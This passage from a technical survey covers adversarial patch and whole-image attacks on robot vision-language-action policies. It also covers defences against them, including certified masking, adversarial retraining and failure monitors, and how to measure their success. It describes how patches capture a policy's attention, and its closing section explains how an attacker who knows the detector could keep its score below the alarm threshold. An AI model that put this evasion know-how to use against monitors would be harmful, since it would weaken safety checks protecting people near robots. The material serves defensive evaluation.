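A patch of 38 by 38 pixels fills about 3% of this image. Xu and colleagues use patches of 50 by 50 pixels, so these masks would give no guarantee against them. Covering them with an 8 × 8 set would require masks 71 pixels wide, each hiding 10% of the image instead of 7%. In tests by Lu, Peng and colleagues, success fell as the masks grew, and also when the mask size stayed fixed and the certified patches grew. A finer grid of smaller masks worked better, especially for OpenVLA-OFT, but the additional masks require more policy calls.

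### Checking one masked prediction against every second mask

For each mask $i$, the policy computes an action chunk $A_i$, called the anchor, from the image with that mask in place. The program then adds each mask $j$ in the set as a second mask, and the policy computes a new chunk $A_{i,j}$. If every $A_{i,j}$ is close to the anchor, the robot executes the anchor.

Suppose only mask 5 covers the patch. With mask 1 as the anchor, the patch remains visible and can distort the action. When the program adds mask 5, the patch disappears and the action changes sharply, so the program rejects this anchor. With mask 5 as the anchor, the patch is already hidden and the second masks hide only harmless parts of the scene, so the action should change little, as long as the policy can work with parts of the image missing.

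Two action chunks almost never match exactly, so the program measures how far apart they are. It takes the difference in each command number, divides it by the largest difference possible from the anchor's value, and averages the results over the movements that the robot will execute. If a number can range from −1 to 1 and the anchor's value is 0.5, the largest possible difference is 1.5. A second prediction of 0.2 then has a distance of 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

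Some pairs of masks disturb even a clean policy more than others, because one pair may hide bare table and another the gripper. Lu, Peng and colleagues therefore recorded the distances for each pair in clean episodes and took their 95th percentile, $Q_{i,j}$, as the pair's normal scale. If this scale is 0.02 for the table pair and 0.10 for the gripper pair, a distance of 0.05 counts as 2.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The program accepts anchor $i$ if

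$$\max_j \frac{d(A_{i,j}, A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon} \le \tau$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\tau$ is the conformal threshold from separate clean episodes.

An episode earns a certificate only if the program finds an acceptable anchor at every policy call. Its score is therefore

$$S = \max_q\, \min_i\, \max_j\, z_{q,i,j}$$

where $z$ is the scaled distance at call $q$. The inner maximum finds the worst second mask, the minimum finds the best anchor, and the outer maximum finds the worst call of the episode. One ambiguous image is enough to lose the certificate. The robot then executes the anchor with the smallest disagreement found so far. This fallback choice is rough, because the program abandons each anchor at its first failed check and never learns how badly it would have done on the rest.

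### What the proof guarantees

The proof starts from the covering condition, which ensures that some mask $j^*$ hides the whole patch. With that mask in place, the attacked and clean images are identical, because the mask overwrites every pixel that differed:

$$M_{j^*}\big(M_i(x^{\text{attacked}})\big) = M_{j^*}\big(M_i(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

The program does not identify which mask is $j^*$, but an accepted anchor has passed the check against every mask, including $j^*$. The executed action is therefore within a known tolerance of an action the policy would compute from an image that contains none of the patch.

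This argument holds regardless of what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it, even for a white-box attacker who also knows the masks and the threshold. Such an attacker can push the action to the edge of the tolerance or prevent the program from accepting any anchor, but cannot make it accept an action outside the tolerance.

The guarantee doesn't cover an attack such as PGD-10, which can change every pixel. Wherever the program places its two masks, most of the altered image remains visible, and all the predictions may agree on the same wrong movement. The program would then certify that movement even though the proof doesn't apply. The same can happen with two separate patches, or with one patch that exceeds the size limit. The program can't measure the patch, so the builder has to justify the limit from the robot's surroundings. This is hardest for a wrist camera, because a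 printed patch looks larger as the hand approaches it.

A second camera complicates the covering condition, because the same patch appears in different places in the two images. A builder could be sure of hiding it in both by pairing every mask for one camera with every mask for the other, but two sets of 64 masks would give 4,096 pairs.

A valid certificate covers the robot's actions but does not guarantee that the task succeeds. The patch-free prediction comes from an image with two parts hidden, and the policy might fail on such images even without an attack. The small deviations that the certificate permits can also add up over an episode. Lu, Peng and colleagues therefore prove task success only under a further condition, which they call dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires every episode to succeed if all its actions stay within the tolerance of such patch-free predictions.

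This condition is adapted from *PatchCleanser*, a defence for image classifiers. For a classifier, a tester can check the equivalent condition on a given picture by trying every pair of masks. For a robot, the condition covers every sequence of actions within the tolerance, so no finite number of trials can establish it. Trials with random masks can make it more plausible, but the guarantee of task success still assumes that the condition holds.

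### Counting the policy calls

With an 8 × 8 mask set, the fastest case takes 66 calls: one on the unmasked image, one for the first anchor and 64 for the second masks. In the worst case, every anchor fails only at its last check, which takes 64 × 65 + 1 = 4,161 calls.

An attack can slow the search. If only mask 40 covers the patch and each of the 39 earlier anchors fails at that mask, the program makes 41 calls for each rejected anchor and 65 for the accepted one, or 1,664 in total. Zhu and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per decision for undefended OpenVLA. At that speed, running the calls one after another would take about 17 seconds in the fastest case, seven minutes in this example and 18 minutes in the worst case.

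A builder can shorten these times considerably. A graphics processor can handle several masked images at once, and a policy that outputs action chunks needs the search only once per chunk. The order of the two masks doesn't change the resulting image, so reusing earlier predictions would roughly halve the worst-case time. Even so, a robot that must react within a fraction of a second would need far fewer masks or a much faster policy.

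### Defended and certified success

Lu, Peng and colleagues tested four policies against printed-style patches and against textures on object surfaces. An episode counts as a certified success only if the robot completed the task and the program accepted an anchor at every call. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Policy | Patch: defended | Patch: certified | Texture: defended | Texture: certified |
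|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Certified success is counted from episodes with particular attacks, so the 94.0% for OpenVLA-OFT is not a guaranteed minimum against every patch of the permitted size. A different patch could cause the program to reject every anchor at some call, and the robot would then continue without a guarantee and might fail.

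The certification rates are also surprisingly high for the chosen threshold, which should certify only about half of clean episodes. OpenVLA-OFT earned a certificate in at least 94% of the patched episodes, and an attack is unlikely to make the policy more consistent. Perhaps the calibration episodes were harder than the test episodes, or many of them had the same score. A builder should measure how often clean episodes earn a certificate before relying on the threshold.

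The simulation results do not include the undefended policy under the same attacks, so the benefit of the defence is hard to judge, especially for π0. In the earlier tests by Lu, Yu and colleagues, π0 still succeeded in 86.0% of episodes with a patch computed on OpenVLA. If the new tests used a similar patch, a success rate of 83.5% with the defence would be no improvement. The defence probably does help against textures, since the textures from Chen and colleagues made π0 fail in 71.8% of episodes without a defence.

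Lu, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on images with two masks before testing it. Its defended success of 94.0% is far above the 68–77% that other researchers report for ordinary OpenVLA on clean images, so the extra training must have improved the policy in general. The table therefore doesn't show how much the masks contributed.

Textures raise a different problem, because if the altered surface belongs to the object that the robot must pick up, the mask that removes the attack also hides the object. Certification then requires the policy to choose nearly the same action without seeing its target. That is possible in LIBERO if the policy has learned where objects usually are, but it would be much harder on a table where people move things around. On the Long suite, defended success under textures was only 37% for OpenVLA and 40% for OpenVLA-OFT.

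The real-robot test used π0.5 on a Piper arm for one pick-and-place task, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded in 90% of clean trials, 40% with a patch, and 60% with the patch and the defence. Half of the defended successes were certified, for a certified success rate of 30%. With the patch present, the robot succeeded in only two more trials with the defence than without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

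### Four ways to retrain

Retraining usually means adversarial training, in which the developer creates attacked images during training and teaches the network to respond to them as it would to clean ones. Published methods differ in which images they create and what they train the network to preserve.

Xu and colleagues (October 2025) fine-tune only the vision encoder. If $E_0$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder and $E$ the one in training, the objective is

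$$\min_E\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v')-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is a clean image and $v'$ the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the encoder's response to clean images unchanged. The second pulls its response to a patched image toward what the original encoder would have computed without the patch. The attack keeps improving the patch during training, and the developer starts again from random noise every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder meets many patterns. The rest of the policy needs no change, since the encoder's output should look familiar to it.

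Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that matching features in general isn't enough, because a patch can also capture the policy's attention. Their own patch, AGSD, draws the attention of the tokens that determine the action onto itself. It also disturbs the image features and how well they match the instruction. Their defence, SARF, again fine-tunes only the encoder, but with three terms:

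$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{features}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{attention}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{geometry}}$$

All three terms compare the policy in training with a frozen copy that receives the clean image. The first compares the direction of each token's features. The second, which has the largest weight, compares where the action tokens attend. The third compares how pieces of the image relate to each other, counting mainly the pieces relevant to the instruction.

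Whole-image changes need different training. The RobustVLA method, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, adds two terms to π0's ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{out}}$$

π0 produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ measures errors in those steps. The input term $L_{\text{in}}$ measures the same errors after a disturbance to the image or instruction, with the correct action unchanged. At each training step, an algorithm chooses the kind of disturbance, favouring those that currently do most harm but still trying the others. The method then adds a three-step PGD change within 8/255. The output term $L_{\text{out}}$ uses small changes to the demonstrated actions, also chosen to cause the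 largest error.

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies an attacker who interferes with the camera and needs no access to the policy. The attacker can shine a laser into the lens, project a picture onto the scene, disrupt the camera's data connection with electromagnetic signals, or disturb its image stabiliser with ultrasound. As a defence, the researchers simulated six camera attacks and continued ordinary training with the resulting images making up 30% of the data. The policy learns to produce the demonstrated action whether the image is clean or disturbed.

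### How much retraining helps

The next table collects the main simulation results. The second row comes from *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, in which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Xu and colleagues to OpenVLA-OFT and then computed new patches against the retrained policy. This row covers only the Goal and Long suites, with patches in both cameras.

| Retraining method | Policy | Test | Success under attack, before → after | Clean success, before → after | Attack recomputed after retraining? |
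|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | their own patch | 0% → 34.2% | 74.7% → 73.3% | not reported |
| Same method, retested | OpenVLA-OFT | same type of patch | 16.1% → 64.6% | 95.2% → 94.5% | yes |
| SARF | OpenVLA | AGSD patch | 0% → 71.4% | 76.8% → 76.6% | yes |
| RobustVLA | π0 | 17 ordinary disturbances | 62.6% → 76.6% | 96.0% → 95.5% | no optimised image attack |
| *Phantom Menace* | OpenVLA | six camera attacks, medium strength | 27.7% → 50.9% | 76.5% → 73.7% | attacks don't use the policy |

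Clean success barely changes in any row, so the main drawback of retraining is the training itself. Lu, Chen and colleagues report a drop in clean success of about 3%. In their detailed figures, the drop is nearly three points for OpenVLA but averages only about 1.4 over four policies.

Against patches computed on the original OpenVLA-OFT, the retrained policy succeeded in 96.2% of Goal episodes and 85.2% of Long ones. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues recomputed the patches on the retrained policy, with the same budget of 50,000 steps, these rates fell to 85.4% and 43.8%. On Long, nearly half of the apparent robustness came from testing with a patch made for different weights. The retrained policy still did much better than the original, which succeeded in only 22.2% of Goal episodes and 10.0% of Long ones.

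In the original tests on OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues found that their retraining also helped against patches by Wang, Han and colleagues. Average success reached 21.7% with the patch that maximises movement errors and 38.6% with the one that misdirects the hand. With a patch of random noise, success rose from 53.3% to 72.9%, almost the clean rate, so the encoder may have partly learned to ignore conspicuous squares in general. On Long, success remained below 14% against all three optimised patches.

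Results from retraining vary between studies. On the Goal suite with OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues measured 26.1% success against their patch after retraining, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured 60.4%. Both used the same kind of attack and defence, so the details of the training or the patch must matter a great deal.

The retraining method of Xu and colleagues has a more basic weakness against AGSD. In the SARF paper, OpenVLA retrained with that method still failed in 96.6% of episodes with the AGSD patch. With SARF, the failure rate was 28.6%, compared with 23.5% on clean images. Removing the attention term raised SARF's failure rate on Spatial from 17.0% to 87.5%, which supports the idea that the patch works by disrupting attention. Removing the feature term raised the clean failure rate from 14.4% to 31.6%, so that term mainly preserves performance on clean images.

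Zhang, Yin and colleagues recomputed the AGSD patch against the retrained policy, but kept its original objective of capturing attention, which SARF trains the policy to resist. An attacker could instead search for any pattern that maximises the error in the movement. Wang, Han and colleagues' patch does this, and SARF kept average failure to 26.8% against it, but the paper reports a recomputed patch only for AGSD. Recomputing the movement-error patch against the retrained policy would be a harder and more informative test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues name adaptive attacks by other groups as future work.

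SARF also has the best results on a real robot. On three tasks with a PiPER arm, with 100 trials per task and condition, a printed AGSD patch reduced average success from 72.0% to 23.0%. Retraining by the method of Xu and colleagues raised success under attack to 40.7%, and SARF raised it to 65.0%. The difference between the two methods is too large to be chance, but the experiment tested only one kind of attack, the printed patch.

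### Whole-image attacks remain open

RobustVLA is the only one of the four methods that trains on PGD changes to the whole image, and it uses the same limit of 8/255 as PGD-10. That would make it the natural candidate for defending against PGD-10, but Guo and colleagues didn't test it against that attack. Their 17 disturbances include random noise, dead pixels, rotated images, reworded instructions and pushes to the arm, but no image attack computed against the finished policy.

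The method raised average success over six image disturbances from 62.6% to 90.0%, and success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 93.8%. Training on randomly chosen disturbances gave an overall average of about 62%, no better than the original π0, so the way the method selects disturbances matters. The gain was smaller for disturbances that affected the movement, such as external pushes, where success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. On a real arm with 25 demonstrations of one task, success under disturbances was 92.5%, compared with 37.5% for π0.

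Resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to PGD-10, which made OpenVLA-OFT fail far more often than strong random noise did. RobustVLA also trains against a three-step attack, and a policy that withstands three steps may still fail against ten. A builder who needs protection from whole-image attacks should test the retrained weights against PGD-10 before relying on this method.

The results of *Phantom Menace* have a similar limit. The training data contained the same six attack types as the test, so the results don't show how the policy would handle a new one. Gains also varied widely. On the Object suite, retraining raised OpenVLA's success under ultrasound blur from 0% to 66.6%, but under electromagnetic truncation only from 0.6% to 3.4%. Truncation splices together parts of different frames, and retraining cannot restore information that the camera has lost.

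### Reusing one task's defence on another

Each new task may require another round of retraining. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a way to reuse the retraining from one task for another. The developer subtracts the original encoder's weights from the retrained encoder's and adds the difference to the encoder of the other task's policy. The encoders for both tasks must have the same architecture and starting weights.

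A difference learned on the Spatial suite raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under fixed two-camera patches from 22.2% to 87.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 68.6% on Long. Averaging the differences from Spatial and Object did worse, at 76.6% and 62.0%. The two differences point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and their average is shorter than either typically is. The researchers therefore stretched it to the mean length of the two:

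$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert+\lVert\Delta_2\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\bar\Delta}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average, with a length of 7.8, and the mean length is 10.6. The stretched version, which multiplies the average by about 1.35, reached 95.4% and 79.4% success, close to retraining on the target tasks. Doubling the average reduced success to 74.2% and 54.4%, so a larger change isn't always better.

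Recomputed patches lowered the stretched version's results to 81.2% and 46.6%. In physical trials with π0 on four tasks, this version raised success under a printed patch from 20.3% to 45.8%, compared with 48.5% for retraining on each task and 68.0% without a patch. The transferred defence also has the same weaknesses as its source. Against AGSD, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 2.0% of episodes with differences learned by the method of Xu and colleagues, but reached 71.8% on Goal and 43.2% on Long with those learned by SARF.

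### Retraining together with a detector

None of these retraining studies ran the retrained policy with a detector. Lu, Peng and colleagues came closest when they fine-tuned OpenVLA on masked images and then protected it with *CertVLA*. The combination worked well against patches, but there are no results for the fine-tuned policy alone, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the training and how much from CertVLA's check.

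In principle, retraining could complement detection by reducing the damage from attacks that a detector misses, but it could also interfere with detection. Xu and colleagues and Zhang, Yin and colleagues both train the encoder to give patched images the same features as clean ones. A detector that looks for unusual features, such as a probe or the joint-sensor check, would then have less to find. This does no harm if the policy still completes the task, but the patches that cause failures even after retraining may also become harder to detect.

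After retraining, a builder has to refit the detector and reset its threshold. The response to an alarm also matters more. SARF completed 71.4% of tasks with the AGSD patch in view, and a detector that stopped the robot whenever the patch appeared would reduce that to zero. A retrained policy therefore needs either a detector that predicts failure rather than the presence of a patch, or a response that lets the robot continue.

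## Measuring defended success

How the robot responds to an alarm determines what the defended success rate can show. If the robot stops, an alarm can turn a success into a failure but not the reverse. If the robot repairs the image, tries again or calls a person, an alarm can also turn a failure into a success.

### Why stopping can never raise success

Trinh and colleagues tested their fused monitor under the abstain-on-flag rule, which ends an episode at the first alarm and doesn't count it as a success. If $R$ is the raw success rate and $F$ is the share of episodes that would have succeeded but raised an alarm, the defended success rate is

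$$D = R - F$$

$F$ cannot be negative, so $D$ cannot exceed $R$, however good the detector is. Under this rule, nothing that happens after a stop affects the result, so the researchers could apply the monitor to recorded episodes without running the robot again.

Defended success cannot distinguish a monitor that never raises an alarm from an ideal failure monitor, which stops every episode that is going to fail and no others. Under PGD-10, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 49.8% of episodes with no monitor, and it would get the same score with either of these monitors. A perfect attack detector would rank last, because it would flag every attacked episode and get 0%.

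The measured rates were 42.2% with actions alone, 42.2% with equal weights and 48.8% with text alone. Text alone came closest to the undefended rate of 49.8% because it seldom fired. Under the rule used here, no detector can raise success above the undefended rate, as the paper acknowledges, although its abstract presents this as a finding about fusion. The 95% interval for the change at equal weights, from −9.8 to −5.7 percentage points, therefore measures only how much the monitor reduced success.

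With equal weights, the monitor lowered success on clean images from 93.0% to about 85.2%. The loss was 10.7 points on Object, 10.0 on Spatial, 6.7 on Long and 4.0 on Goal. Using text alone lowered success by about 3 points on average, as did using actions alone. About 47 of the 51 false alarms at equal weights stopped an episode that would have succeeded. That share, 92%, is almost the same as the policy's clean success rate, so episodes that were about to fail were not noticeably more likely to be stopped.

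A loss in percentage points can also look small just because there were few successes to lose. Under PGD-10, the equal-weight monitor lowered the success rate by 2.7 points on both Long and Goal, but it stopped 4 of 77 successes (5%) on Goal and 4 of 27 (15%) on Long.

### Completed, stopped and unprotected episodes

It is more useful to sort attacked episodes into three outcomes: the robot completes the task, the monitor stops it, or it fails without an alarm (an unprotected failure). All three shares can be calculated from the published percentages. If $T$ is the trigger rate, the share of unprotected failures is $1-D-T$, and the share of episodes that would have failed if the monitor had not stopped them is $T-(R-D)$.

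The table applies this calculation to the five weights, each with 600 episodes under PGD-10. The outcome shares and the shares of failures and successes stopped are derived figures, which Trinh and colleagues do not report in this form.

| Weight on text | Completed | Stopped | Unprotected failure | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Clean episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 49.8% | 0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
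| 0 (actions alone) | 42.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 24% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 40.8% | 22.5% | 55% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 27.7% | 30.2% | 40% | 15% | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 42.8% | 23.7% | 33.5% | 33% | 14% | 9.0% |
| 1 (text alone) | 48.8% | 4.2% | 47.0% | 6% | 2% | 3.7% |

The action-only and equal-weight monitors had the same defended success, but the equal-weight monitor stopped 120 of the 301 failures and the action-only monitor stopped 73. The text-only monitor had the highest defended success, even though it let 282 failures run to the end. Defended success was lowest at a text weight of 0.25, where the monitor stopped more than half of the failures.

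As with the trigger rates, these figures don't show which weight is best, because the false-positive rates differ. A looser threshold for the action score would also have stopped more failures.

Episode length probably makes all five monitors look better than they are, because failed episodes run longer and give a monitor more chances to fire. If successes take half as long as failures, random alarms frequent enough to stop 15% of successes would stop about 28% of failures. On that assumption, the equal-weight monitor's 40% is better than chance, but the action monitor's 24% is not. Comparing episodes over the same number of steps would show whether each monitor beats chance.

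Defended success doesn't distinguish stopped episodes from unprotected failures, as the results on RD-VLA show most clearly. RD-VLA never succeeds under PGD-10, and its success stayed at 0% even though the action score flagged every attacked episode. But the outcomes changed from 100% unprotected failures to 100% stopped episodes, which could be a large improvement in safety if the alarms came before the arm did any harm.

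### What a stop is worth

The value of stopping an episode depends on whether a person or backup system can then complete the task. At equal weights, the monitor stopped 166 attacked episodes, 46 of which would have succeeded. A backup that completed more than 28% of the stopped tasks would raise total success above the undefended rate. On clean images, 47 of 51 stops interrupted a success, so the backup would have to complete 92% of the stopped tasks to match the undefended rate. If the backup is a second attempt, a fair comparison also gives the undefended robot a second attempt.

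If nobody finishes the stopped tasks, the trade-off between lost successes and prevented failures depends on how common attacks are. The equal-weight monitor would lose about three successes for every failure it stopped if one episode in ten were attacked, and about nine if one in a hundred were. That could be worthwhile for a robot that handles glass next to a person, but hardly for one that sorts soft toys.

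Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, put such trade-offs into a formula. They studied ordinary failures, with no attacker, and assumed that the robot resets and starts again after each alarm. A monitor then lowers the average cost of completing a task only if its false-alarm rate on otherwise successful episodes is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta + C}$$

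Here $p$ is the share of episodes that fail, $d$ the share of those failures that the monitor flags, and $c$ the cost of one step. $T_f$ is the length of a failed episode and $t_d$ the average time of the alarm, so the numerator is the running time that early stops save. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. It consists of $\Delta$ (one reset minus the running time saved by cutting the episode short) and $C$ (the expected cost of completing the task from the start).

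One of their monitors measures how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre between decisions. With OpenVLA-OFT on altered LIBERO scenes, 13.7% of episodes failed and the monitor flagged 87.9% of those failures, on average at step 133 of 220. The researchers counted running a typical successful episode as a tenth of a reset. Under their formula, the monitor is then worth using only if it raises false alarms in no more than 1.0% of successful episodes, but it raised them in 7.25%. Each completed task took the equivalent of 0.08 more resets with the monitor than without one. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than about 3%.

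Five conventional measures of accuracy or timing had mostly favoured using the same monitors, in 61 of 75 results across 15 combinations of monitor and test set. When measured by cost, none of the 15 combinations was reliably better than never intervening.

This cost model includes only time and resets. It omits the benefit of preventing a broken object or an injury, which is often the main reason to stop a robot under attack. Including that benefit would raise the permitted false-alarm rate. The excess cost also depends on the response to an alarm. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the reset with a short scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases any object it holds and backs away, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, with no change to the monitors.

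### How soon the alarm has to come

An alarm can be correct and still come too late to save the task. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how quickly the chance of recovery disappears. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with the type of patch designed by Xu and colleagues, removed the patch after a set time, and let the policy continue with clean images. The table gives the share of episodes it then completed, counting only those it could complete without an attack.

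| Patch removed | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| when it first disturbs the actions | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| one action chunk later | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| two chunks later | 64.9% | 75.0% |
| five chunks later | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Five chunks last only two seconds, and the policy still completed 95.7% of the Long tasks after two seconds with a meaningless patch. The size of the errors doesn't explain the difference either, because the policy completed 89.9% when the researchers disturbed its actions by the same amount in random directions. A defence that removed the adversarial patch perfectly, but two seconds late, would therefore still lose most of these tasks.

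Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the policy to take over while the patch stayed in view. On Long, it completed 47.4% of tasks when it took over after one chunk and 20.5% after five, compared with 7.7% for the original policy. Ordinary adversarial training gave almost the same results, 48.7% and 21.8%, so the delay mattered far more than the choice between these training methods. The test covered only 26 episodes per training run.

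Ordinary failures can also become hard to reverse early in an episode. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved points in 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT episodes and let the policy try again from each point. Only 14 episodes contained a point from which the policy had at least an even chance of success, and the last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. Every monitor usually raised its alarm after that point. But alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so a late alarm alone doesn't show that a detector is badly timed, and tests of timing need random alarms as a baseline.

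Researchers measure the delay in several ways. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* divides the time from the alarm to the start of the failure by the length of the episode. If a failure starts at step 120 of 200 and the alarm comes at step 90, the score is +0.15. On new tasks with OpenVLA, one version of the *SAFE* detector scored −0.272, so its alarms came more than a quarter of an episode after the failure started. The score covers only failures that the detector caught, so a detector that catches only the most obvious ones can score well. Seligmann and colleagues propose AUCPDT, which assesses accuracy and earliness together over all thresholds.

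These measures count time from when the task goes wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, define the failure time as when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls badly enough to need help. For an attack, the count should start earlier, when the altered image first affects the actions. Wu and colleagues set this start at the first of two consecutive decisions in which the patch changes the action more than a meaningless patch does in 95% of cases.

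### The normalised recovery rate

When a defence lets the robot continue, researchers often report how much of the lost success it restored. Yu and colleagues call this the normalised recovery rate:

$$\text{NRR} = \frac{S_{\text{defended}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}$$

All three terms are success rates, and the clean and attacked ones are measured without the defence. A value of 0% means the defence restored none of the lost performance, and 100% means it restored clean performance. Zhu and colleagues use the same idea under the name ARR.

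| Defence | Test | Clean | Attacked | Defended | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-sensor check (Wang, Xu and Li) | OpenVLA, real arm, 20 trials | 95% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| *ActFovea* (Yu and colleagues) | π0, simulation, 2,000 episodes | 93.0% | 49.3% | 90.3% | 94% |
| *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues) | π0.5, real arm, 10 trials | 90% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

These values can't be used to rank the three defences, because the tests differed in almost every other way too. For example, *ActFovea* was tested against a fixed pattern, and the joint-sensor check against an optimised patch. *CertVLA* also certified half of its successful trials, which the recovery rate doesn't reflect. The small samples add uncertainty. *CertVLA* had ten trials, and would score 60% with one more defended success or 20% with one fewer.

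The recovery rate becomes meaningless when an attack does little harm. In the simulated tests by Wang, Xu and Li, π0 succeeded in 95% of Object episodes both on clean images and with the patch by Xu and colleagues, so the denominator is zero. With the patch by Lu, Yu and colleagues, success was 97%, slightly above the clean rate. The defence raised it to 98%, but this small gain gives a recovery rate of −50%. The rate can also exceed 100%. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA reached 71% with the defence under one attack, compared with 68% on clean images without it, which gives a recovery rate of 104%. Chance is the most likely explanation, since each success rate comes from 100 episodes.

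The recovery rate also leaves out any harm the defence does on clean images, and it can never be positive for a monitor under abstain-on-flag. The equal-weight fused monitor scores about −18%. The text-only monitor scores about −2%, again because it seldom raised a flag.

### What a report should contain

A report on a defence should give success rates for clean and attacked images, each with and without the defence. It should divide the episodes that did not succeed into those the defence stopped and those it left unprotected, and state how many of the stopped episodes would have succeeded. In a simulator, the builder can check this by running the same episodes without the defence. On a real robot, the monitor can first record its alarms without acting on them, as long as a person is ready to intervene. The report should also give the time to alarm alongside the share of attacks detected.

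The share of tasks a robot completes at least once is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per task, because more attempts make at least one success more likely. Zhu and colleagues report that the robot completed 95% of tasks at least once with their defence. Their main test had six attempts per task, and a robot with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would complete about 98% of tasks at least once.

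Every rate also needs an interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automatically generated robot policies, uses the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Six successes in ten trials, the defended result of *CertVLA* on the real arm, are compatible with a true rate between 31% and 83%. Four in ten, the result without the defence, are compatible with 17% to 69%. For the joint-sensor check, the intervals are 58–92% with the defence and 11–47% without it, so the evidence of a benefit is much stronger.

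Detecting small improvements takes far more trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at a 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks, which narrows the confidence interval to about ten percentage points either side when the success rate is near 50%. Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a graded score. But a defence can improve partial progress without helping the robot complete more tasks, so a graded score can't replace the success rate.

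Episodes of the same task aren't fully independent, so treating them as independent makes intervals too narrow. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues first estimated the extra resets per completed task from one monitor by resampling episodes, and got an interval of 0.03 to 0.14. When they resampled whole tasks instead, the upper end rose to 0.28. A result from 600 episodes of 40 tasks may therefore be a less reliable guide to a new task than its sample size suggests.

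Paired runs make better use of the same number of trials. The builder runs each episode with and without the defence, using the same starting position, random seed and patch placement, then counts the episodes whose outcome changed. Suppose a defence raises success from 50 to 60 out of 100. If it rescued 12 episodes and spoiled 2, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time, compared with about 20% if it rescued 30 and spoiled 20. This is the exact McNemar test, which *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) uses to compare robot policies on identical object placements. The test suits defences that let the robot continue. It is uninformative under abstain-on-flag, because the defence can then only spoil episodes.

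Pairs that restart in the middle of an episode need an exact copy of the robot's state. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard saved state omits the gripper controller's last command and some settings that affect how the scene looks. Restoring an incomplete state changed some pixels by up to 198 levels out of 255, enough to make a policy follow a different trajectory even without an attack.

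The last item is computing time, including both the average delay and the longest, because the average can hide long pauses such as the repair searches of Zhu and colleagues. Seligmann and colleagues warn that added delay can disturb the robot's movements and lead it into unfamiliar situations. A simulator that waits for each decision does not show this effect, so the defended success rate should come from a test in which the scene keeps moving while the defence computes.

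## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A defended success rate describes only the attacks tested. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for other images that make the robot fail its task while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a test in which the attacker ignores the defence is "of very limited utility". Such a test can expose a useless detector, but passing it is only a minimum requirement.

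Dangerous inputs can be too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, yet an attacker who searches for that input may find it quickly. A standard attack such as PGD-10 does search for harmful inputs, but it ignores the detector, so another image within the same pixel limit might do as much harm without triggering an alarm.

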